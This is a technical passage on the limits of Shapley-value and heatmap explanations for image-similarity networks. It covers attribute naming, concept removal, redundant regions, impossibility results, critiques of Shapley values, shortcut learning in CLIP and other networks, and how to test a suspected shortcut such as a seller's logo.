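A tester can also build a network whose correct map is known in advance. Hamilton and colleagues constructed a similarity score that doesn't depend on the left half of one picture's feature map. Kernel SAM gave that half zero, as it should, but Grad-CAM highlighted parts of it. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all positions, so its map can't reflect that the score uses a channel only on the right. Grad-CAM had passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, so passing them doesn't guarantee that a heatmap describes the model correctly.

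The face network in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* could provide a more realistic test. One version embeds five overlapping patches of the face separately, averages the five vectors, and still makes over 99.7% of decisions correctly on LFW. Removing a patch from the average shows exactly what it contributed. With five patches per face, computing the exact Shapley values takes only 32 scores. Comparing these values with those from greyed-out or blurred patches would measure how much each baseline distorts the map.

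Other tests control the pictures instead of the network. In *Found in Translation* (2025), researchers pasted another person's eyes onto a face and checked whether the map marked the eyes as dissimilar, which it did. This check is useful, but it establishes only where the pictures differ. The paper cites evidence that face networks process a face as a whole, so new eyes might also change how the network represents the nose and mouth, and a map that marked those areas too could be correct.

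Collages allow both kinds of control. Roberts and colleagues used a single image per class in their Multi-CIFAR-10 collages, so that changes in similarity came from swapping objects and not from differences between two pictures of the same object. If the adjustment they made to the embeddings when comparing baselines works, similarity follows the share of common objects, and one-sided masking should give every shared object the same value and every other object zero.

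## What a region's score leaves out

A region's Shapley value doesn't show which property of the region the network matched, even when the value is exact and the baseline is well chosen. Suppose the query image and the retrieved image both show a red striped shirt, and the shirt has a value of 0.7. The network may have matched the colour, the stripes or the cut. Hiding the shirt behind a grey patch removes all three at once, so the map is the same in each case, and more model runs won't distinguish them.

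A region's score doesn't show which property of the region, such as its color or shape, affected the similarity. Editing the picture can show this, for example by repainting one of the pickaxe heads, but someone has to think of each property first and find a way to change it without changing the others.

### Naming the property with SANE

Plummer and colleagues proposed a method called SANE (Salient Attributes for Network Explanation), which adds a word such as "golden" or "striped" to the heatmap. It trains a second network to recognise labelled attributes, 205 for fashion photographs and 85 for animals. For each attribute, this network gives a confidence a and a map n of where the attribute appears. Training encourages at least one correct attribute's map to resemble the similarity heatmap m. SANE then picks the attribute with the highest value of

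$$w_1\,a+w_2\cos(m,n)+w_3\,t$$

where t estimates how useful the attribute is to the similarity network in general, and the weights come from a search on held-out data. The heatmaps came from RISE, but a Shapley map could take their place.

To test the chosen attribute, Plummer and colleagues replaced the picture with others that lacked the attribute but were otherwise as similar as possible, and measured the relative change in the similarity score. They also tested adding a missing attribute. These are the average changes in per cent:

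| Attribute chosen by | Fashion, removed | Fashion, added | Animals, removed | Animals, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −6.3 | 25.3 | −8.5 | 2.1 |
| t alone | −8.5 | 28.0 | −22.0 | 3.4 |
| SANE without t | −10.9 | 27.1 | −10.7 | 6.0 |
| Full SANE | −11.8 | 31.5 | −24.1 | 6.2 |

The full method does best in every column. But when an attribute is removed from the animal photographs, most of the effect comes from the general ranking t, which is the same for every pair. The test is also noisy. Adding a random attribute to a fashion photograph changes the similarity by 25.3%, probably because the replacement photograph differs in many other ways.

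Plummer and colleagues' user study gives some further support. Participants who saw SANE's attributes instead of heatmaps guessed correctly 68.9% of the time on fashion photographs and 61.3% on animal photographs, both higher than participants who saw no explanation. Adding the heatmap raised accuracy to 70.0% on fashion but lowered it to 52.5% on animals. The groups were small, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

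SANE can only name properties that someone has labelled. Plummer and colleagues also tried grouping image patches that the heatmaps highlighted, which needs no labels. On fashion photographs this did nearly as well as labelled attributes (−10.3 for removal and 30.2 for addition), but a person still has to decide what the patches in each group have in common.

### Removing concepts from the embedding

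Roberts and colleagues look for properties in the embeddings themselves. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Each direction is a "concept". If a and b are the embeddings of the two pictures, and concept k has direction v_k and strengths p_k and q_k in them, its importance is

$$e_k=\bigl[s(a,b)-s(a-p_kv_k,\,b)\bigr]+\bigl[s(a,b)-s(a,\,b-q_kv_k)\bigr]$$

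A concept can be scored by removing it from each of the two embeddings separately and adding the resulting drops in similarity. This leaves the pixels unchanged, and the altered embeddings stay closer to ordinary ones than the embeddings of masked pictures do.

For a striped shirt matched with a striped blouse, the most important of 1,500 concepts was number 1184. The image patches that activated it most strongly all showed stripes, so Roberts and colleagues named it the stripe concept. Another of the top five seemed to represent the contrast between the garment and its background. Few people would list that as a fashion attribute, so the method can find properties that SANE would miss.

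Roberts and colleagues checked the concepts on collages with known contents. Removing a concept that two collages shared lowered their cosine similarity in 91% to 95% of pairs, depending on how many other objects differed. They also swapped the concepts that distinguished two collages, which should leave the similarity unchanged. The median change was within 10%.

Their other main result is weaker than it looks. A linear regression on the 1,500 importances predicted the cosine similarity of new pairs with an R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 when they blurred areas of the picture instead. But they also prove that if the score is a dot product and the dictionary rebuilds the embeddings exactly, the importances always add up to twice the score. The regression could therefore succeed by halving the sum of the importances, even if the method consistently credited stripes with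 the effect of the neckline. With 2,000 concepts, R² fell to −14.8, far worse than always guessing the average score. But that regression had only 2,400 training pairs for 2,000 coefficients, so we may learn little about the concepts from this failure either.

The method assumes that embeddings are sums of separate directions, so it may miss relations between objects. Retraining the autoencoder may produce different concepts. In one example, removing the "truck" concept from a collage lowered its similarity to a collage with a car but no truck, presumably because trucks and cars share wheels and windows. Because the method changes the embedding, nobody knows what edit to the photograph would have the same effect.

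### Two logos that share one effect

Redundant regions cause a different problem. Suppose the baseline score is 0.1 and a picture contains two identical logos. Either logo alone adds 0.4 to the score, and both together also add 0.4. A third region, a handbag, always adds 0.3, so the full score is 0.8.

| Region | Shapley value | Fall in score when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First logo | 0.2 | 0 |
| Second logo | 0.2 | 0 |
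| Handbag | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both logos | 0.4 in total | 0.4 |

The logos split their shared effect equally, like the dog's face and collar in the earlier example. The map therefore ranks the handbag first, although the logo design accounts for more of the score. Someone who checks the map by hiding one logo sees no change in the score and may conclude that logos don't matter. The problem grows with the number of copies, so a watermark repeated ten times would get 0.04 per copy and could almost disappear from the map. This is worrying because real networks sometimes rely on logos.

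A duplicate can also shift credit to a region that hasn't changed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows this for a data table with a redundant column, using conditional filling. The same arithmetic applies to pictures. Suppose the score rises by 0.6 only when the handbag and a logo are both visible. If the picture has one logo, the handbag and the logo get 0.3 each. If it has two logos and either one is enough, the handbag gets 0.4 and each logo gets 0.1, so the logos' combined share falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

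Treating the two logos as a single player fixes the first example, because the pair then scores 0.4 and ranks first. This requires knowing that the logos are interchangeable, which interactions between pairs of regions in the same picture can reveal. The Shapley-Taylor index for the two logos is −0.4, which shows that each makes the other redundant.

Redundancy also makes networks harder to compare. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. The proof, which was checked with the proof assistant Lean, needs only the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rely on different features. If every handbag in the training data has both a logo and a distinctive clasp, one training run may produce a network that relies more on the logo, while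 another produces one that relies more on the clasp. A faithful ranking has to change between the two networks, so it isn't stable. A heatmap can still be accurate for one network, but it may not describe the next version.

### From an average to a prediction

People often use a heatmap to predict what would happen if the picture changed. A Shapley value is poorly suited to this because it averages the effect of hiding a region over many combinations of visible and hidden regions. The case where every other region stays visible has a weight of only 1/n, where n is the number of regions. With 50 regions, 98% of the weight goes to cases where at least one other region is also hidden.

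A region's score, which is based on hiding the region, doesn't show how changing it would affect the output. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. For someone with x = 1, the output is 2, so the Shapley value of x is 2. This person might conclude that a higher x would raise the output further, but the output is already at its maximum, and any change to x would lower it.

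*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of example into a general theorem about every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Completeness is another name for efficiency. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function and baseline.

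The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary over a range around its actual value, and the baseline must include values outside that range. Second, the set of possible models must be varied enough to include models that show the behaviour of interest within that range and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition.

Now take any two behaviours to tell apart, such as "the output rises when the feature increases" and "the output falls". A rule looks at the attribution and chooses one. Specificity is its worst-case probability of being right when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

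$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing.

Suppose a picture has one region, with a brightness of 0.8 and a score of 0.6, and the baseline is a grey with a brightness of 0.5 and a score of 0.4. The region's value is the difference between the scores, 0.2. This value doesn't show whether increasing the brightness to 0.85 would raise the score, lower it or leave it the same, because the calculation doesn't use the score at 0.85. The proof extends this to many features by constructing a model that has any given attribution together with any given behaviour near the actual input.

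This worst-case result shows that any such rule fails on some networks, but the network someone wants to explain may not be one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examined average performance. For a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the output's change 25% to 50% of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which contained small pictures. They tested whether SHAP could identify if increasing a feature would raise the output and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all cases. On the pictures, however, plain gradients and LIME were also close to random guessing, and the features were single pixels. SHAP's image software hides blocks of pixels together, so it is unlikely to distinguish one pixel from its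 neighbours. These results are good evidence against using a heatmap to choose pixels to edit, but they don't show that the values of whole regions are equally uninformative.

The theorem does not rule out every use of attributions. They determine the behaviour of linear models, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Extra knowledge about the data or the training might also rule out the models that cause the problem. The simplest alternative is to run the model on the changed input. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if a model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether it responds to small changes in ten pixels, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. Many questions about a heatmap need far fewer runs; for example, one run shows whether the score stays high without both logos.

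### Credit for features that play no part

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue in a series of papers that Shapley values can give credit to features that don't matter for the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) starts from a set of features that guarantees the prediction, which means that if these features keep their values, the output stays the same whatever values the others take. Such a set is minimal if removing any feature breaks the guarantee. A feature that belongs to no minimal set is irrelevant to the prediction.

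One of their examples has three features, each 0 or 1. The first is a switch: if it is 1, the output copies the second feature, and if it is 0, the output copies the third. For the input (1, 0, 1), the first two features guarantee an output of 0, and the third is irrelevant because the switch selects the second. If hidden features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the Shapley values are −0.25, −0.375 and 0.125. The third feature gets credit because Shapley values average over all orders of revealing the features, and in some orders it is revealed while the switch is still hidden, when there is an even chance that the output copies it.

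A fixed baseline, which most image heatmaps use, has the same problem. If every hidden feature is set to 0, the third feature's Shapley value rises to 0.5. The second feature, which the output copies, gets a Shapley value of 0 because it equals its baseline.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 61.7% of them, at least one input gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature had the largest value of all. These percentages overstate how common the problem is, because a function counts if any one of its 16 possible inputs shows it. Counted by input, the figures are about 10% and 0.16%. Neither count predicts how often this happens in heatmaps, because a neural network is not a random function of four features. *A Refutation of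 Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for functions with any number of variables.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with a numerical output, which is closer to a similarity score:

| | Second feature is 0 | Second feature is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First feature is 0** | −0.5 | 1.5 |
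| **First feature is 1** | 1 | 1 |

When both features are 1, the output is 1, and the first feature alone guarantees this output. Revealing the first feature before the second raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, but revealing it after the second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so the first feature's Shapley value is 0, while the irrelevant second feature gets 0.25.

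### The formula or the value function?

One reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so they need not agree. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this objection and answers that earlier advocates had promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get zero. That promise is ambiguous. The dummy property gives zero only to a feature that never changes the value function. In the switch example, the third feature changes the value function whenever the switch is hidden, so the property does not require its score to be zero. This guarantee is weaker than many users assume.

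Kumar and colleagues describe a defence of independent filling by Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly, who favour it because it never gives credit to a feature that the model ignores for every input. Merrick and Taly also treat Shapley values as explaining why the model gives this output rather than the output for a chosen reference. This is a reasonable way to read a heatmap if the reader knows the baseline. Kumar and colleagues respond that the values still don't correspond to specific actions, because each value averages many differences and the effect of changing one input is only one of them. They also cite researchers who exploited the unnatural inputs that independent filling creates. These researchers built discriminatory models that behave differently on KernelSHAP's samples and so look fair in the explanation.

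The most important reply is that many of the objections concern the value function. *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) treats choosing a value function as a separate problem from computing Shapley values, and notes that expectations can break the dummy property because they depend on the data as well as the model. The critics have moved towards this position. Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values in explanation "fundamentally flawed" in 2023, but with Létoffé they now blame the value function and propose corrected scores. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) sets out properties that a value function should have, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the choice of value function.

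One corrected value function gives a set of features the value 1 if the set guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the table above, the first feature then gets 1 and the second gets 0, as they should. For a numerical output, Létoffé and colleagues count the prediction as unchanged if the output moves by no more than a fixed amount.

Scores based on a guarantee would be hard to use for image similarity. The guarantee would have to hold for everything the hidden regions might contain, including patterns designed to fool the network. Perhaps only the full set of regions would meet it, in which case every region would get the same value. These scores are also never negative, so the map couldn't show which regions lowered the similarity.

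The correction doesn't solve the problem of shared credit either. In the example with two logos and a handbag, suppose that each region is either visible or hidden and the score has to stay at 0.8. The handbag and either logo are then enough to guarantee that score. The corrected values are 2/3 for the handbag and 1/6 for each logo, so the handbag gets twice as much credit as the two logos together, although the logos add more to the score.

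## Shortcuts, and whether a heatmap reveals them

People often make heatmaps to find out whether a network relies on a shortcut, a feature that gives the right answer on the available data for a reason unrelated to the task. If a search engine matches two handbags because both photographs have the same seller's watermark, the watermark is a shortcut. Ordinary tests can miss it, because the network still does well if the test pictures contain the same watermark.

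### Text on X-rays, logos on trucks and people holding fish

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looks for shortcuts in networks that learn embeddings without labels for the final task. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The paper explains similarity scores with BiLRP, which works backwards through the layers to score pairs of regions, so none of its findings came from SHAP.

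One of the networks was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues combined two collections of chest X-rays. One, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), predates the pandemic, so all its images are COVID-negative. The other, hosted on GitHub, draws on many sources and has 342 positive and 193 negative images. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP gave pairs of COVID-positive X-rays high similarity scores because of text-like annotations in both images.

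A linear classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's embeddings had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over positive and negative images. It got every NIH image right, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2%, and it labelled ten of the 25 negative ones (40%) positive. With so few images, the true rate could be well above or below 40%. The overall accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because a rule that ignored the lungs and called every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would score about 82% on the same test set.

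The gap between the two sources fits the BiLRP finding, because their annotations differed. But X-rays from different hospitals also differ in equipment and patients, so the gap doesn't prove that the annotations caused the errors. Erasing the text and running the classifier again would have been a more direct test.

The truck experiment is stronger because it changed the pictures. BiLRP traced the original CLIP model's similarity scores for garbage trucks to a printed logo in the lower left corner. A classifier built on CLIP's embeddings identified eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy. When Kauffmann and colleagues added a similar logo to all 400 test images, accuracy fell to 80.5%, and 55.1% of the errors were other vehicles misclassified as garbage trucks. For the three comparison networks, that share was under 15% and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Removing the five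 CLIP feature maps that responded most to text restored its accuracy on the images with logos to 85.0%.

These results are for a classifier, but the embeddings changed too. Kauffmann and colleagues plotted them with t-SNE, which draws similar vectors as nearby points. CLIP's embeddings of trucks with and without the logo formed separate clusters, while the logo had no significant effect on the plots for the other networks.

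The third case involved 16 kinds of fish. In the pairs that Kauffmann and colleagues examined, the similarity came from people in the photographs, often anglers holding their catch. CLIP responded mainly to faces, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two networks trained without labels or captions, responded to bodies. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of classifiers built on each network:

| Network | All fish images | With people | Without people |
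|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Network trained with labels | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

Kauffmann and colleagues rebalanced the classes among the images with people so that a person's presence no longer helped to identify the fish. They attribute the lower accuracy to the shortcut. But three of the four networks did even worse on images without people, so only the result for Barlow Twins clearly suggests that people misled the network. The types of error are better evidence. On images with people, over 70% of the errors by SimCLR and Barlow Twins assigned the fish to one of the six classes in which people appear most often, compared with 55.4% for the network trained with labels.

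Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts mainly to how the networks learn. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and words or faces in a picture help with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of the same photograph, and a person in the centre is often enough to match them. Two networks can therefore take different shortcuts on the same pictures, and each needs its own check.

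### When a SHAP map would show the same cue

The truck logo suits SHAP because it is compact. Hiding it in one picture should lower the similarity to another picture with the same logo, so its region should be red. The map is less clear if the region is much larger than the logo. A logo of 40 × 15 pixels fills about a fifth of a 56 × 56 square, the size that Partition SHAP reaches with 500 evenly spread model runs. The whole square would be red, and a reader might attribute the similarity to the wheel next to the logo. Several copies of the logo would also share the credit, as in the earlier two-logo example.

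Baniecki and colleagues found a link between the word "doll" and a patch reading "dollar", which shows that a masking method can find printed text, at least when the model compares a picture with a caption.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested SHAP on image classifiers. They took photographs of similar bird species and assigned one of two labels to each at random, so that the birds gave no information about the label. They then altered part of every picture that had one of the two labels, using a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. A classifier could do well only by detecting the alteration. Of 100 classifiers, 70 were over 95% accurate.

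For these classifiers, nearly all the attribution should fall inside the area that the alteration could affect. SHAP did best of the five methods, but it put an average of only 69% of its attribution there. A random map would have put about 40% there, because the area covered 40% of the picture on average. SHAP was therefore only about halfway between a random map and a correct one.

A map is even less likely to show a cue that is missing from the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that had learned to rely on a planted patch. A Grad-CAM map of a misclassified picture without the patch could not reveal this reliance. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a planted marker. On pictures without the marker, the Grad-CAM map still peaked at the marker's usual position 92% of the time, compared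 with 56% for a plain gradient map.

SHAP would probably miss an absent marker if the baseline were blur or a plain colour similar to the empty corner, because hiding the corner would hardly change the picture. Using patches from other catalogue pictures as the baseline could expose the absence. If the query image and some of the patches contain the marker, restoring the empty corner in place of those patches removes a match, so the corner turns blue.

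A cue that covers the whole picture causes a different problem, because no single region contains it. Suppose two photographs share a yellow cast that adds 0.30 to their similarity score, spread evenly over 50 regions, and a matching buckle in one region adds 0.05. With a grey baseline, each region gets 0.006 for the cast. The buckle's region gets 0.056, more than nine times as much as any other, although the cast contributes six times as much as the buckle in total. With a blurred baseline, the cast remains in the hidden regions, so its 0.30 becomes part of the baseline score and the map shows only the buckle.

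Blurring removes fine scanner noise, but it also removes edges and texture, so the heatmap can't show how much of a region's value is due to the noise.

Kauffmann and colleagues found a cue of this kind in a system that detects manufacturing defects by comparing each photograph with photographs of normal products. Pixel heatmaps mostly marked the real defects, but part of the score came from the background for no obvious reason. They then divided the score by frequency as well as position and found that the background's contribution came mostly from high frequencies (rapid changes in brightness from one pixel to the next), including noise and wood grain.

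To test whether this mattered, they switched to a resizing method that smooths out such fine detail. The system then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, even though the pictures were better quality. Adding a blur step before training largely prevented this increase. The pixel maps had given some sign of a problem but did not show what it was.

### Do people find shortcuts they are not looking for?

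In the examples so far, the researchers either planted the cue or were experts looking for one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on a planted cue. Only one of the two groups of participants knew about possible shortcuts.

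The study compared three kinds of explanation with a control group that saw only the model's predictions. SmoothGrad produces heatmaps from averaged gradients. TCAV measures how sensitive the classifier is to a concept that someone has chosen in advance, such as stripes. Influence functions show which training pictures affected a prediction most. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Flawed model, not warned | Flawed model, warned |
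|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation were less enthusiastic about the flawed model than the control group, but they did not reject it. Only participants who were warned and used TCAV rejected it. SmoothGrad's heatmaps lowered the median rating by one point, with or without a warning. The heatmaps therefore seem to have raised some doubts without making the problem clear.

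Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. On hand X-rays with a hospital tag, the maps of a model that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map showing only the tag, but the maps of a normal model that did not rely on the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61. When the cue was a blurred background, the methods were unreliable even for someone who knew what to look for. All four methods in this comparison used gradients, and none was SHAP.

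*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare different types of explanation and reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some may detect unknown shortcuts. This doesn't contradict the user study, because an explanation can contain evidence of a shortcut without making it obvious to a user.

False alarms are also a problem for one member of the SHAP family. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers on 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, classifiers trained on the first version scored 0.92 on similar pictures but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, so they relied on it.

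The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. On pictures with the watermark, its pixels got about twice the average importance, regardless of how the classifier had been trained. One of the five methods, Gradient SHAP, estimates attributions from gradients. Across the first two versions, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 68% of the variation in the watermark's importance for Gradient SHAP, while whether the watermark had predicted the animal during training explained only 2%.

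Some of the importance given to the watermark may be justified, even for classifiers that had never seen one. They scored 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.85 when the watermark appeared mostly on dogs, so the watermark did affect their outputs. Gradient SHAP also multiplies gradients by pixel differences from a baseline, which is a weakness that masking methods need not share. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values, the watermark's importance fell. They did not test SHAP maps made by hiding regions, so it is unclear how much of the problem applies to those.

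A shortcut based on the lightness of the whole picture gave similar results in an experiment that divided importance among hue, lightness and saturation instead of among regions. Four of the five methods gave lightness more credit in bright pictures than in dark ones, whatever the classifier had learned. Replacing regions with colour properties therefore doesn't guarantee that a map will identify a diffuse cue correctly.

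Confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's beliefs, makes such errors harder to notice. If a heatmap covers the handbag, someone who expects the network to match handbags has little reason to look further, even if a colour cast accounts for most of the score. Zhou and colleagues point out that agreement with human judgement shows only that an explanation is plausible, because a model can reach the same answer as a person by a different route. The NFT study's claim that SHAP "correctly" discarded two words has this weakness.

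Suspicion can also mislead people. In a well-known example from 2019, a heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and the watermark was more common in one class than the other. Many people took this as proof that heatmaps reveal shortcuts, but the results of Clark and colleagues suggest that the map might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had learned nothing from it. A developer can also design a model that looks harmless under such explanations.

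### Checking a suspected cue

A heatmap is more useful for suggesting possible shortcuts to test. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a study in which radiologists used heatmaps to look for reliance on arrows, side markers and image borders in lung images. The researchers then generated versions of the images with a different COVID-19 status to see which features changed.

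The same approach works for image similarity. Suppose a shop suspects that its search engine matches handbags by a seller's logo in the corner of the photo. It should first write down what it expects and what result would count against the suspicion. For example, adding the logo to both photos should raise the score more than adding a plain patch of the same size, while adding it to only one photo should not raise the score. The shop also has to decide whether relying on the logo would be wrong. A brand name on the bag itself may be a good reason for a match, but a seller's logo added to the photo is not.

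The next step is to edit the pictures and recompute the scores. Removing the logo from pairs that have it shows how much it contributes to existing matches, and inserting it into pairs without it shows whether it can raise a score by itself. Both tests are worth doing because an edit can leave traces that affect the embedding. For a diffuse cue, the edit has to cover the whole picture, for example by correcting the colour cast or changing the resizing method.

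The shop can then recompute the heatmap with different baselines, such as blur, grey and patches from other pictures. A printed logo should keep a positive value with all three if the patches don't contain it. A colour cast should contribute to the map with a grey baseline but almost disappear with blur, so a large difference between those two maps may point to a colour cast. The results of the edits don't depend on the baseline, so they are better evidence than the map if the two disagree.

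One pair of pictures is not enough to show that the model relies on the logo. As *ExSum* (2022) points out, people who say that a model relies on a watermark usually mean that it does so for any picture with the watermark, not just the few they have looked at. The shop should choose pairs at random, because picking those with striking heatmaps would exaggerate the effect. If the logo's effect has a standard deviation of 0.10 across pairs, the average over 200 independent pairs has a standard error of about 0.007.

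Heatmaps can also be combined over many pictures. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up attributions by type of object, which helps when a cue is rare or moves around. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests whether the rankings differ between models. The block method works best for cues that stay in the same place. Comparing the network with one known not to use the cue also helps identify false alarms like those Clark and colleagues found.

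Finally, the shop should repeat the edits on unrelated pairs, such as a handbag and a shoe. Suppose it gets these average scores:

| Edit | Similar handbags | Unrelated products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Logo in one picture | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Logo in both pictures | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Plain patch in both pictures | 0.72 | 0.22 |

Adding the logo to both pictures raises the score by 0.10 for similar handbags and by 0.15 for unrelated products. A plain patch raises it by only 0.02 in each case, so the network responds to the shared logo, even when the products are unrelated. But two unrelated products with the logo score only 0.35, far below the 0.70 for similar handbags without it. The logo could change the order of handbags with close scores, but it would rarely put a shoe above a similar handbag.
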